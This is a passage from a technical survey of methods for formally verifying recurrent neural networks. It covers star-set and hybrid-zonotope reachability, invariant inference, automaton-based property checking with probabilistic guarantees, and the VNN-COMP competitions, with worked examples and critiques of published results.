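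For the input that required the most computation, all 4,181 output sets contained violations, so a verifier that only had to refute the claim could have stopped at the first set.

### One set, with "unknown" as a possible verdict

To stop the list from growing, Tran and colleagues replace each split by an over-approximation. If the sum $z$ entering an unstable neuron lies between $l$ and $u$, they introduce a new predicate variable $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ for the neuron's output and require

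$$\alpha_{\text{new}} \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} \ge z, \qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l).$$

These inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains both pieces of the ReLU graph. Each step now ends with one star, and a layer of $n$ neurons adds at most $n$ variables and $3n$ constraints to it.

The triangle keeps both lower limits on the neuron, whereas a method based on linear bounds must choose one lower line. In the network that stores a signed number, parallel lines made the bound grow at every step, but the triangles keep it at the true value of 1.

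However, a single star is always convex, and exact reachable sets often are not. In the same network, at least one of the two neurons is always zero, so the exact set consists of two line segments, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The relaxed star fills in the triangle between them, including the point $(0.5, 0.5)$. Checking whether the two neurons never both exceed 0.2 therefore returns "unknown" with the relaxed star, although two exact stars would prove it.

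A single star can also be slow. Placing the triangles well requires good values for $l$ and $u$. Computing them takes up to $2n$ linear programs per layer at each step, and these programs get larger as the star accumulates variables. Tran and colleagues therefore let the user choose a relaxation factor. At 0 per cent, the verifier computes every range by linear programming. At 100 per cent, it uses only the quick estimates. In between, it solves linear programs for the neurons where the triangle is likely to cause the largest errors.

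They tried this on six speaker-recognition networks with the same perturbation of 0.01. Each has one or two small recurrent layers followed by five feed-forward layers of 32 ReLUs. These are the results at twenty steps for four of the networks, with the number of inputs proved robust out of 25 and the verification time:

| Recurrent units | Factor 0% | Factor 50% | Factor 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
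| 4 | 25 (0.13 s) | 25 (0.12 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 8 | 17 (10.6 s) | 17 (12.6 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |
| 2 and 2 | 9 (91.7 s) | 8 (109.7 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| 4 and 4 | 21 (509 s) | 15 (436 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |

Full relaxation took less than half a second on every network. Over all six networks and every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, it proved 1,978 of 2,850 claims, compared with 2,463 without relaxation. It returned "unknown" for the rest.

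The middle setting is less useful than one would expect. On the network with two layers of four units, it proved 17 of 25 inputs at fifteen steps in 114 seconds, while the unrelaxed method proved all 25 in 70 seconds. Loose ranges probably make more neurons look unstable, and each extra one adds an unnecessary triangle relaxation, which makes the remaining linear programs larger.

Anyone implementing the method from the published pseudocode may want to check what the factor means. According to the text, a larger factor means less computation, but the pseudocode multiplies the factor by the number of unstable neurons to decide how many ranges to optimise, so a larger factor would mean more. The measured times match the text.

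### Sparse stars and gated cells

A star that covers many steps takes a lot of memory, and many entries in its matrices are zero. Zhang and Xu credit a 2025 journal article, *Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks*, with making the star method more scalable through sparse stars. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a newer tool that uses sparse stars. The tool removes redundant basis vectors and stores only the non-zero entries of the constraint matrix, neither of which changes the set. It can also reduce the number of predicate variables according to their depth in the computation, which saves more memory but leads to fewer proofs.

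The products in LSTM and GRU cells pose a harder problem. Affine maps, half-space intersections and Minkowski sums always turn stars into stars, but products do not. Let two stars both be the segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and multiply a point of one by a point of the other, entry by entry. The result has the form

$$\big(st,\ (1-s)(1-t)\big), \qquad 0 \le s, t \le 1.$$

This set contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$. For the midpoint, the two equations would require $s + t = 1$ and $st = 0.5$, but two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. A star contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so the set of products is not a star. A sound verifier has to enclose it in a larger star, even before it deals with the sigmoid and tanh.

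*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) extends the NNV tool to two LSTM classifiers and one that combines convolutional and LSTM layers. The method passes stars through the LSTM cell's equations one operation at a time, so the result's soundness depends on a valid enclosure for each product. As in POPQORN, the robustness test bounds each score separately, so it does not use the predicate variables that the scores share.

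*StarV* instead encloses each combination of activation functions and product as a whole, using what its developers call a 3D geometric approach. They tested it on an LSTM and a GRU that read handwritten digits. Sparse stars with linear programming proved the most images robust. Auto_LiRPA, a tool that uses linear bounds, proved just as many for small perturbations and fewer for larger ones, and POPQORN proved the fewest. But the sequences had only two steps, so this test shows little about how errors build up over time.

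### Many sets in one formula

The exact star method keeps a separate star for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. A hybrid zonotope can hold all the patterns in one formula, because some of its variables have only two possible values:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b + c \;:\; \xi^c \in [-1,1]^{n_g},\ \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b},\ A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = d \,\}.$$

The columns of $G^c$ and $G^b$ are the continuous and binary generators, which act like basis vectors. Each choice of the binary variables gives one convex set, so $n_b$ binary generators can represent up to $2^{n_b}$ convex sets. For example, $0.25\,\xi^c + 0.75\,\xi^b$ describes the two separate intervals $[-1, -0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$, which a single star cannot represent.

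The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, one along the horizontal axis and one rising diagonally, so one binary variable is enough to select between them. In the one-neuron network, 20 binary variables could replace a million stars. The worst case is still exponential, because checking whether a hybrid zonotope meets the unsafe set requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and the solver may have to search through the binary choices. But the solver can discard many choices together and stop at the first overlap, whereas the star method lists every piece in advance.

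*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) applies these sets to control systems with neural controllers. Zhang and Xu extend the method to a loop in which one RNN models the plant and another controls it. They stack the two networks into a single RNN with more layers and feed its output back as its next input.

In such a loop, the old hidden state and the new input both derive from the same initial state, so a Minkowski sum, which treats them as independent, would be too large. For example, suppose a neuron subtracts its new input from its old state, and both equal the same number $s$ between 0 and 1. The true result is 0, but treating the two as independent gives every value from −1 to 1. Zhang and Xu avoid this with an operation they call the constrained product, which pairs two hidden states only if the same values of $\xi^c$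 and $\xi^b$ produce both.

### Linking the first state to the last

The central object in their method is the state-pair set

$$S_t = \{\,(x_1, x_t) : x_1 \in \mathcal{X}\,\},$$

which pairs every initial state in a chosen domain $\mathcal{X}$ with the state the loop reaches at step $t$. To build it, Zhang and Xu pass the domain through every layer at every step, always carrying along the variables that describe $x_1$. For ReLU networks whose hidden states start at zero, the result is exact.

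Both forward and backward reachable sets can be computed from this set of pairs. To compute the forward set from a set of initial states $\mathcal{X}_1$, the verifier keeps the pairs whose first entry lies in $\mathcal{X}_1$ and takes their second entries. To compute the backward set for a target $\mathcal{T}$, it keeps the pairs whose second entry lies in $\mathcal{T}$ and takes their first entries. Both sets are again hybrid zonotopes.

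A loop that replaces $x$ by its absolute value needs only two ReLUs, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On the domain $[-1, 1]$, the pairs $(x, |x|)$ form a V. The forward set of the initial states $[-0.2, 0.4]$ is $[0, 0.4]$. The backward set of the target $[0.5, 1]$ consists of two intervals, $[-1, -0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$, so even a simple target can have a backward set in several pieces.

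Like the star method, this method keeps the description of earlier steps without building an unrolled network. Each unstable ReLU adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations. These additions accumulate over the time steps, so the set still gets more complex as the horizon grows.

Zhang and Xu therefore let the user cap the number of binary variables. They rank the unstable neurons across every layer and time step by the area of the triangle between the two pieces of the ReLU graph. The neurons with the largest areas stay exact, up to the cap, and the others get the triangle relaxation, which in this representation means letting a binary variable take any value between −1 and 1. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and the result is exact once the cap covers every unstable neuron.

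Their score is the true area, $-lu/2$. For the corresponding ranking in the star method, Tran and colleagues print $u(u-l)/2$, the area of a larger triangle that extends down to the horizontal axis. The two scores can rank neurons differently. A neuron with $l = -0.1$ and $u = 1$ has a true area of 0.05, and one with $l = -0.6$ and $u = 0.6$ has a true area of 0.18, but the printed score ranks the first neuron higher, at 0.55 against 0.36. Ranking by the printed score can waste computation but can't make the verifier unsound.

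The cap affects backward sets in the same way. If the verifier relaxes both ReLUs in the absolute-value loop, the V-shaped graph becomes a filled triangle, and the backward set for $[0.5, 1]$ becomes the whole domain. That includes 0, which never reaches $[0.5, 1]$ because the loop maps it to itself.

### Why backward sets matter and why few exist

A backward set contains every initial state in the domain that leads to the unsafe region at a given step, so an engineer can see which starting conditions to exclude. A failed forward analysis may give the engineer only one unsafe run. Zhang and Xu suggest that backward sets could also help in designing safe controllers.

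They recommend forward sets for proving safety. The initial states usually fill a small part of the domain, and a small set makes fewer neurons unstable. A backward computation has to cover a domain large enough to contain all the starting states of interest before anyone can tell which of them matter.

The backward direction is harder, partly because ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so a single state can have infinitely many predecessors. Without a bounded domain, the backward set may be unbounded. In an RNN, $x_{t+1}$ depends on both the visible state $x_t$ and the hidden state, so a verifier can't just work out which values of $x_t$ lead to the target and then repeat the calculation one step earlier. State-pair sets avoid this problem by starting from a known hidden state and following every trajectory forward. Their backward sets therefore apply only to runs that begin with that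 hidden state, not to a network that has already been running for a while.

Backward sets have already been computed for feedback systems more generally. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) over-approximates them for nonlinear plants and general activation functions. When Zhang and Xu call the topic largely unexplored, they mean for recurrent networks. They note that earlier work on isolated RNNs computed forward sets, while research on RNNs in control loops concentrated on stability.

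Their description of earlier work leaves out the counterexample sets of Tran and colleagues. With these sets, Tran and colleagues had already solved a backward problem, since the sets contain all the input sequences that lead to an unsafe output. Earlier work had not provided the set of initial states for a network in a closed loop.

### Two small examples

Zhang and Xu first trained an RNN with 10 hidden units to imitate a controlled double integrator, an object whose acceleration is the control input. They computed its forward set at step 5 under five caps, and the set shrank as the cap rose.

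Their main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with two positions and two velocities as the state. One RNN with 4 hidden units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates a controller that plans its actions by optimisation. The horizon again ends at step 5, which is four updates of 0.1 seconds each. These updates involve 48 hidden ReLUs, but the number of unstable ones was small:

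| Step | Unstable ReLUs so far | Patterns at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 |

With a cap of 9, the forward sets were exact. With a cap of 2, they were larger and contained the exact ones, as expected from the theory. The backward calculation then gave the initial states that lead into a small unsafe region at step 5.

The example shows that the method works, but not that it scales. It has at most 512 patterns at step 5, whereas the star method handled 4,181 sets in about six minutes on a different network. Zhang and Xu ran their code on an ordinary desktop computer but give no running times, so we can't tell how much time the binary variables save or how much a higher cap would add. The exact sets describe the two trained networks, not the carts themselves.

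Two details of the example do not match the theory. The equations also apply ReLU to the output, which would make every state after the first non-negative, but one velocity in the unsafe region must be between −0.36 and −0.28. The experiment must have used a different output layer or shifted variables. Zhang and Xu also display the unsafe runs as the Cartesian product of the backward set and the sets reachable from it at each later step. If one unsafe run goes from $a$ to $a'$ and another from $b$ to $b'$, the product also contains the sequence from $a$ to $b'$, which the network may never produce. Their formal definition excludes such sequences because it requires each state to follow from the one before.

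## How can a claim be proved for sequences of any length?

Star sets and hybrid zonotopes describe the states a network can have at particular steps, so a proof that uses them holds only up to the horizon. A proof for every length needs one set that contains the possible states at every step, and an invariant is such a set.

In the one-neuron network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between −1 and 1, the interval $[0, 2]$ is an invariant. It contains the starting value, 0, and whenever $h_{t-1}$ is in the interval, $h_t$ is too, because ReLU's output is never negative and the sum inside it is at most $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. The neuron's value therefore never reaches 2.1, however long the input sequence is.

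To prove a claim, the invariant must also not overlap the unsafe set. Each of these conditions involves at most one copy of the update, so a verifier for feed-forward networks can check them. To confirm that no step leaves the interval, the verifier searches for an $h$ in $[0,2]$ and an $x$ in $[-1,1]$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h + x) > 2$, and finds none.

Finding the set is harder than checking it. The set of all safe states often fails the check even when the claim is true. Suppose the unsafe set is the interval from 2.05 to 2.1. The neuron never enters this interval, but 2.15 counts as a safe state, and an input of 1 moves the neuron from 2.15 to 2.075, which is unsafe. The check therefore fails even though the network never reaches 2.15, and the verifier has to find a smaller set that excludes this state. Because the unbounded question is undecidable, no search for invariants can succeed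 on every true claim.

### Bounds that grow with time

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz automated the search in a tool called RnnVerify, which they describe in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. The tool turns the RNN into a feed-forward "snapshot network" that represents a single, unspecified time step. An ordinary input replaces each neuron's stored value, and one more input, $t$, represents the step number. The snapshot network is only one neuron larger than the RNN, whatever the horizon.

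The stored value could now be any number, so the tool limits it by a bound that depends on the step:

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\le\; v_{t-1} \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

Here $v_{t-1}$ is the neuron's value after the previous step, and $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ are constants that the tool has to find. At $t = 1$ both sides are 0, which matches the neuron's initial value.

The paper's running example is a neuron that adds up its inputs, $v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between −3 and 3. The claim is that it stays below 16 for five steps. With $\alpha_u = 3$, RnnVerify sends two queries to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks:

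1. If the old value is at most $3(t-1)$, can the new value exceed $3t$? It cannot, since an input adds at most 3, so the bound is an invariant.
2. If the old value is at most $3(t-1)$ and $t$ is between 1 and 5, can the new value reach 16? It cannot, since it is at most $3 \times 4 + 3 = 15$.

The first query has no time limit, so the bound holds at every step. The second covers only five steps, and the claim is false at the sixth, where inputs of 3 bring the neuron to 18. Every claim given to RnnVerify covers a limited number of steps, and the tool's result doesn't apply to later ones.

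A linear bound could seldom support more than that, because with a positive $\alpha_u$ it eventually passes any fixed limit. For the one-neuron network, the smallest $\alpha_u$ that survives the first query is 1, since the state can be 1 after one step. The second query then limits the state after $t$ steps to $0.5(t-1) + 1$:

| Steps | Limit from the linear bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
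| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 1.999998 |

This is enough to prove that the state stays below 2.1 for three steps, but not for four. The interval $[0,2]$ proves that the state stays below 2.1 at every step, but RnnVerify does not search for constant bounds.

Sometimes even the invariant depends on the horizon. An appendix to the paper adds a second neuron that sums the values of the first. The first can grow by 3 per step, so the second can grow with the square of the time, and no linear bound holds forever. For a horizon of five steps, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz give the bound $9(t-1)$, which holds for those steps but does not pass the tool's own check. At step 4 the bounds allow values of 9 and 27. An input of 3 then raises the first neuron to 12 and the second to $27 + 12 = 39$, above the limit of 36 at step 5. The true maximum at step 5 is only 30,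 so this is the same problem as with the state 2.15. The smallest $\alpha_u$ that passes at all five steps is 15, and in general it is three times the horizon.

### Searching for the constants

With a single neuron, RnnVerify finds $\alpha_u$ by binary search. If a candidate fails the first query, the bound is too tight and the tool raises it. If the candidate passes but does not prove the claim, the bound is too loose and the tool lowers it.

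With several neurons in a layer, each neuron's bound depends on the others. In the paper's example, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 + v_2 - x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v_1 + v_2 + x)$ for inputs between −3 and 3 over three steps. If the second neuron always stayed at 0, $\alpha_u = 8$ would be large enough for the first. But the second can grow by 3 per step. Once its bound allows for that, the first neuron can reach $16 + 6 + 3 = 25$ at step 3, above its limit of 24, so $\alpha_u$ must be larger.

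RnnVerify therefore uses a MILP solver to choose the constants, minimising the total distance between the upper and lower ones. The program grows with the horizon because it contains a copy of the layer for every step. Solving it is still much easier than unrolling, because it treats one layer at a time, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. If the resulting bounds do not prove the claim, the tool runs the solver again and requires every constant to be slightly tighter.

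If the search ends without a proof, the claim may be false, the true invariant may not be linear, or the tool may have used up its allotted attempts. Marabou returns values that violate the claim in the snapshot network, but these values may not occur in the RNN. In the one-neuron example, it could return an old state of 3 and an input of 1 at step 4, which give 2.5, although no input sequence leads to a state of 3. The published pseudocode returns "False" when the search fails, but this result means "unknown".

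The main experiment used the 2,850 robustness claims about speaker-recognition networks on which Tran and colleagues later ran their star method. Each claim concerns only the label with the second-highest score and whether it can overtake the winner at the last step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 claims and left 931 open, though other researchers later disputed the tool's results. The number of proofs out of 25 depended heavily on the network:

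| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz say the decline occurs because the bounds keep growing while the neurons' values mostly do not, as one would expect from the one-neuron example. In a few cases the tool proved more claims at a longer horizon than at a shorter one, which they attribute to numerical instability in the solvers.

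The method's advantage is speed on long sequences. The median claim took 5.4 seconds, although the slowest took an hour and a half. On a smaller network, RnnVerify settled a claim covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had produced no answer after 24 hours.

### Enlarging a set until no step leaves it

Zhang and colleagues look for invariants that do not depend on time in the RNN they trained on the moving-dots task. The network has seven state neurons and runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response. The inputs are constant in the first phase, so running the network once gives the state at the end of that phase. In each later phase, the limits on the inputs are the same at every step, so one invariant may cover the rest of the phase.

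In the experiments, they put limits on the evidence and checked two properties from the first section, a correct decision under consistently strong evidence and resistance to a single contrary sample. A decision counted if the last ten outputs were all above 0.5 or all below −0.5. They defined two other properties but did not test them. One concerns average evidence and is relevant to a debate in neuroscience about whether subjects add up evidence over time. The other concerns outputs that swing back and forth near the end, which is relevant because human subjects sometimes change their minds in this task.

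Their basic method represents the reachable states at each step by a list of convex polytopes. For each polytope, a MILP solver finds every pattern of active and inactive neurons that its states can produce. In a worked example with two neurons, only three of the four patterns occur. The neurons are never both inactive, because the first switches off only for negative inputs and the second only for positive ones. Each pattern corresponds to one piece of the polytope, and the program computes where that piece's corners move. To keep the list short, it first computes rough interval bounds for the remaining steps and drops any polytope the bounds show to be safe.

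One extension is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique from program verification. When the list grows beyond 50 polytopes, the program merges pieces that came from the same polytope into their convex hull. If the merged set leads only to safe outputs, nothing more is needed. If it leads only to unsafe outputs, the claim is false, since the hull contains a state that the network really reaches. If it leads to both, the program returns to the exact pieces it had before merging and continues from there. The number of pieces is finite, so the process ends.

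The other extension tries to turn a polytope into an invariant. The program computes where one step takes the polytope. If the result lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. If not, the program pushes the polytope's faces outward until they enclose the result, then repeats the check. It stops without a proof when the polytope becomes so large that interval bounds can no longer show it to be safe.

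In the one-neuron network, whether the search finds an invariant depends on the starting set. From $[0,1]$, the upper end moves to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it, so the search never stops. From $[0,3]$, one step leads to $[0,2.5]$, which lies inside $[0,3]$, so $[0,3]$ is an invariant. Program analysts often force a search to stop by dropping any bound that keeps moving, an operation called widening. Widening from $[0,1]$ would give all the non-negative numbers, which is an invariant but proves no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues considered widening and judged that it could be too coarse.

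They compared these methods with NNV, the star-set tool, in its exact form and in a form that encloses the sets in boxes. Each run had one processor thread and 100 minutes. The correct-decision property held for 27 of the 30 ranges of evidence. It failed for the three with the weakest rightward or leftward signal on the positive side, around 0.001. The table gives the number of ranges that each method settled:

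| Ranges of evidence | Polytopes | With merging | With invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (19) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Hard, positive (8) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard, negative (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"Simple" here means that interval bounds alone were enough. On the hard positive ranges, the number of polytopes grew rapidly, and invariants helped because the program could stop following any polytope enclosed by an invariant. The hard negative ranges were difficult because the number of faces per polytope reached about 100,000 within 15 steps. Star sets do not store these faces, and NNV took half a second where the polytope methods ran out of time.

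For the property with one contrary sample, the invariant method settled 23 of 48 ranges, while exact NNV settled 29 and was much faster. The paper also reports that each method settled four ranges that the other did not, but that would make the two totals equal, so these figures can't all be right.

The researchers also tried SPACER, a general-purpose model checker that works backward from the bad states in exact arithmetic. It solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours. The polytope programs use ordinary floating-point numbers, and their developers acknowledge that the results are sensitive to rounding.

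An invariant found in this way would hold for a phase of any length. The study uses it only to save work within a run of 110 steps, so its results still apply only to sequences of bounded length.

### "Always" in a control loop

Hosseini and Lomuscio's algorithm tries to prove that an environment controlled by an RNN satisfies a condition $C$ at every step, however long the run. It computes a set that is supposed to contain every action the network can take while $C$ holds, after any history of observations. A MILP solver then checks whether every such action, taken in any state that satisfies $C$, leads to another state that satisfies $C$. If so, $C$ holds throughout any run that starts in a state satisfying it.

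The algorithm uses $C$ itself as the candidate invariant, which is simple but limits what it can prove. Suppose $C$ requires a cart to be within 10 metres of the centre of its track. A cart at 9.9 metres that is moving outward fast satisfies $C$ but is about to violate it, whatever the controller does. The proof fails even if the controller never lets the cart reach that state, so an engineer would have to add a speed limit to $C$. The algorithm also combines every action with every state in $C$, which loses the connection between the network's memory and the cart's position.

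The paper is a three-page extended abstract with no experiments, and it states without proof that the computed set contains every action. Any implementation must also check that the initial states satisfy $C$, which the pseudocode doesn't do.

Two years later, Hosseini and colleagues extended the approach to several agents and to all of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas can nest operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to require, for example, that an agent eventually reach its target and stay there. They combine three procedures from bounded model checking: unrolling, inductive invariants and the search for lassos. A lasso is a finite run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. By repeating forever, it can refute a claim that no finite run refutes, such as the claim that the one-neuron network eventually reaches 1.9. An input of −1 leaves the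 neuron at 0, and repeating that input keeps it there. Hosseini and colleagues report using these procedures to verify unbounded specifications for the first time, in simulated reinforcement learning environments.

The word "always" in a specification does not by itself make a claim unbounded. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a temporal logic for finite sequences and write each claim as

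$$(\varphi\,\{N\}\,\psi)_k.$$

The notation follows Hoare logic, a classic method for proving programs correct. A statement in this notation means that whenever an input sequence of length $k$ satisfies the condition $\varphi$, the outputs of the network $N$ satisfy $\psi$. With $k$ fixed, "always" means "at each of these $k$ steps", and the method first translates every formula into linear inequalities. The formulas make it easy to state conditions on order. For instance, $\varphi$ can require that the inputs keep rising.

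If the claim does not hold for all outputs, their tool estimates what share of the output set's volume satisfies $\psi$. This share can differ from the probability that a random input gives an output satisfying $\psi$. For example, after one step of the one-neuron network, the outputs fill the interval from 0 to 1. If $\psi$ requires a state of at most 0.5, half of that interval satisfies it. But three quarters of the inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs that satisfy it, because all the negative inputs lead to 0.

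Liang and colleagues propagate polytopes much as the moving-dots study does, and simplify any that have too many corners. They tested their tool on five small networks with random weights, using sequences of three or six steps. For rising inputs, only 17 per cent of one network's output volume fell in the second of two classes. They leave inputs of unbounded length to future work.

### A finite automaton in place of the network

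Another approach replaces the RNN with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. Standard algorithms can check whether an automaton meets a specification on words of every length. The inputs must come from a finite alphabet, so the approach suits text or event logs better than sensor readings.

For example, suppose the one-neuron network reads only the letters −1 and 1, and accepts a word if the final state is at least 1.9. An input of −1 resets the state to 0, since half the old state is less than 1. From 0, it takes five 1s in a row to reach 1.9. The network therefore accepts exactly the words that end in at least five 1s. An automaton with six states accepts the same words by counting the latest run of 1s, up to five.

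Most trained networks have no exact equivalent that is so small. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore learn an approximate automaton and let the property decide where it needs to be accurate. The specification is an automaton too, and the question is whether the RNN accepts any word that the specification forbids. The learning uses L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin, which asks for the classification of selected words and builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers. The procedure goes as follows:

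1. L* queries the RNN and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker looks for a word that the automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If it finds one, the program runs the word through the RNN. If the RNN accepts the word, the violation is real and the search is over. If the RNN rejects it, the automaton was wrong, and L* uses the word to correct it.
4. If the model checker finds no such word, the program draws random words and looks for one that the RNN accepts and the automaton rejects. L* uses any such word to correct the automaton. If there is none in the sample, the program reports that the property holds.

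Nothing guarantees that this ends, because an RNN's set of accepted words may be too complicated for any finite automaton.

To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM network to imitate each one with over 95 per cent accuracy. They then checked 138 specifications that were somewhat looser than the original automata. For comparison they used plain random testing, and a method that first learns an accurate automaton and only then checks it. Each run had ten minutes:

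| Method | Average time (s) | Violations found | Average length of violating word | Average queries to the RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn first, then check | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method's final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319 for the method that learns first. A rough automaton is often enough to find a word that may violate the property, and running the RNN once on that word shows whether it does. Random testing found more violations, but in words ten times as long, which are harder to learn from.

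The automaton can also help find more violations from a single one. One network wrongly accepted the word *abcee*. In the learned automaton, the letters *abce* form a loop, which suggests that repeating them doesn't change the network's answer. The researchers tested the words with 1 to 100 repetitions, and the network wrongly accepted all of them. They automated this technique, known as pumping, and found a family of related violations for 81 of the 109 original ones. Their criterion was lenient, requiring only that the network get more than 20 of the 100 words wrong. The loop exists only in the automaton, so the result doesn't extend to words longer than those they tested.

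They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, using records from places such as schools and a hospital. Under the specification, a network must reject any chain that links two people who never met. The property-directed method found a violation in every network within about a second, and each violation was a chain of two people. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned wrong links. However, the chains in the training data had between 5 and 15 people, so the violations were shorter than any chain the networks were trained on.

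### What "property satisfied" guarantees

A violation found by this method is certain, because the RNN has accepted the forbidden word. A verdict that the claim holds is less certain, because it rests on the random sample in the fourth step. For parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, the guarantee is that, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, the forbidden words that the RNN accepts have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under the distribution from which the program draws its words.

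The sample size follows from a short argument. If the words on which the RNN and the automaton disagree had a total probability of $\varepsilon$ or more, then $N$ independent draws would miss all of them with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The program may repeat the test many times with new automata, so it allows the first test an error of $\gamma/2$, the second $\gamma/4$ and so on, which add up to at most $\gamma$. After $n$ earlier tests, it therefore needs

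$$N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + (n+1)\ln 2\right)$$

words. The experiments used $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.0005$. For the first test this gives $2000 \times (7.601 + 0.693)$, or about 16,600 words, and each later test needs about 1,400 more.

The pseudocode for random testing in the same paper swaps the two parameters in the formula, giving $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/(2\gamma^2)$. This did not affect the experiments, where the two were equal. But for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the printed formula gives a sample size of only 1,520 words. A sample of that size would miss violations with a total probability of 0.001 about 22 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

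Even with the right sample size, the program can report that a false claim holds. Suppose the one-neuron network reads random letters, −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the claim is that its state never reaches 1.999999. The claim is false, because 21 inputs of 1 in a row are enough to reach that value. L* first tests the empty word and the two single letters. The network rejects all three, so the first automaton has one state and rejects everything. The probability that a random word ends in 21 or more 1s is below one in two million, so a sample of 16,600 words has less than a 1 per cent chance of including such a word. The program will almost certainly report that the property holds. The guarantee is still correct, because the violating words have a total probability far below 0.0005.

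The guarantee is also weak for long sequences. The program ends each random word with a fixed probability after every letter. If that probability is 1 per cent, the average length is 99, and the probability of generating a word of 757 letters or more is below 0.0005. A network could accept every forbidden word that long and still satisfy the guarantee.

The experiments suggest that such verdicts occur in practice. Random testing found violations in 122 cases and the property-directed method in 109, so the property-directed method missed at least 13. If its average time of 21 seconds covers all 138 runs, at most four runs can have reached the ten-minute limit. In at least nine of the missed cases, it would therefore have reported that a property held although random testing had found a word that violates it.

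## Which test problems and competitions cover recurrent networks?

In most experiments so far, researchers tested their tools on networks they had trained themselves, so the results are hard to compare. A competition gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. Two annual competitions test neural network verifiers. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own, and ARCH-COMP has a category for control systems that contain networks. Neither has a benchmark that its organisers describe as recurrent, although VNN-COMP's organisers have not yet described four of the 2026 benchmarks.

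### What a competition supplies

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances.

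Each network is a file in ONNX, a widely used format that represents a network as a graph of operators such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. The property is in a separate VNN-LIB file, which specifies what would count as a counterexample. To check that the one-neuron network from the first section stays below 1.6 after two steps, the VNN-LIB file would declare two inputs between −1 and 1 and require an output of at least 1.6. A tool returns "unsat" if no such inputs exist, which proves the claim, and "sat" if it finds some, which refutes it. The correct result here is "unsat", because the state after two steps is at most 1.5.

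Each team picks one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have a graphics card but fewer processors. Teams chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). This stops teams from tuning their tools to the exact instances, but they can still prepare for a known type of problem. The developers of NNV, the star-set tool, for example, adapt their approach to each benchmark.

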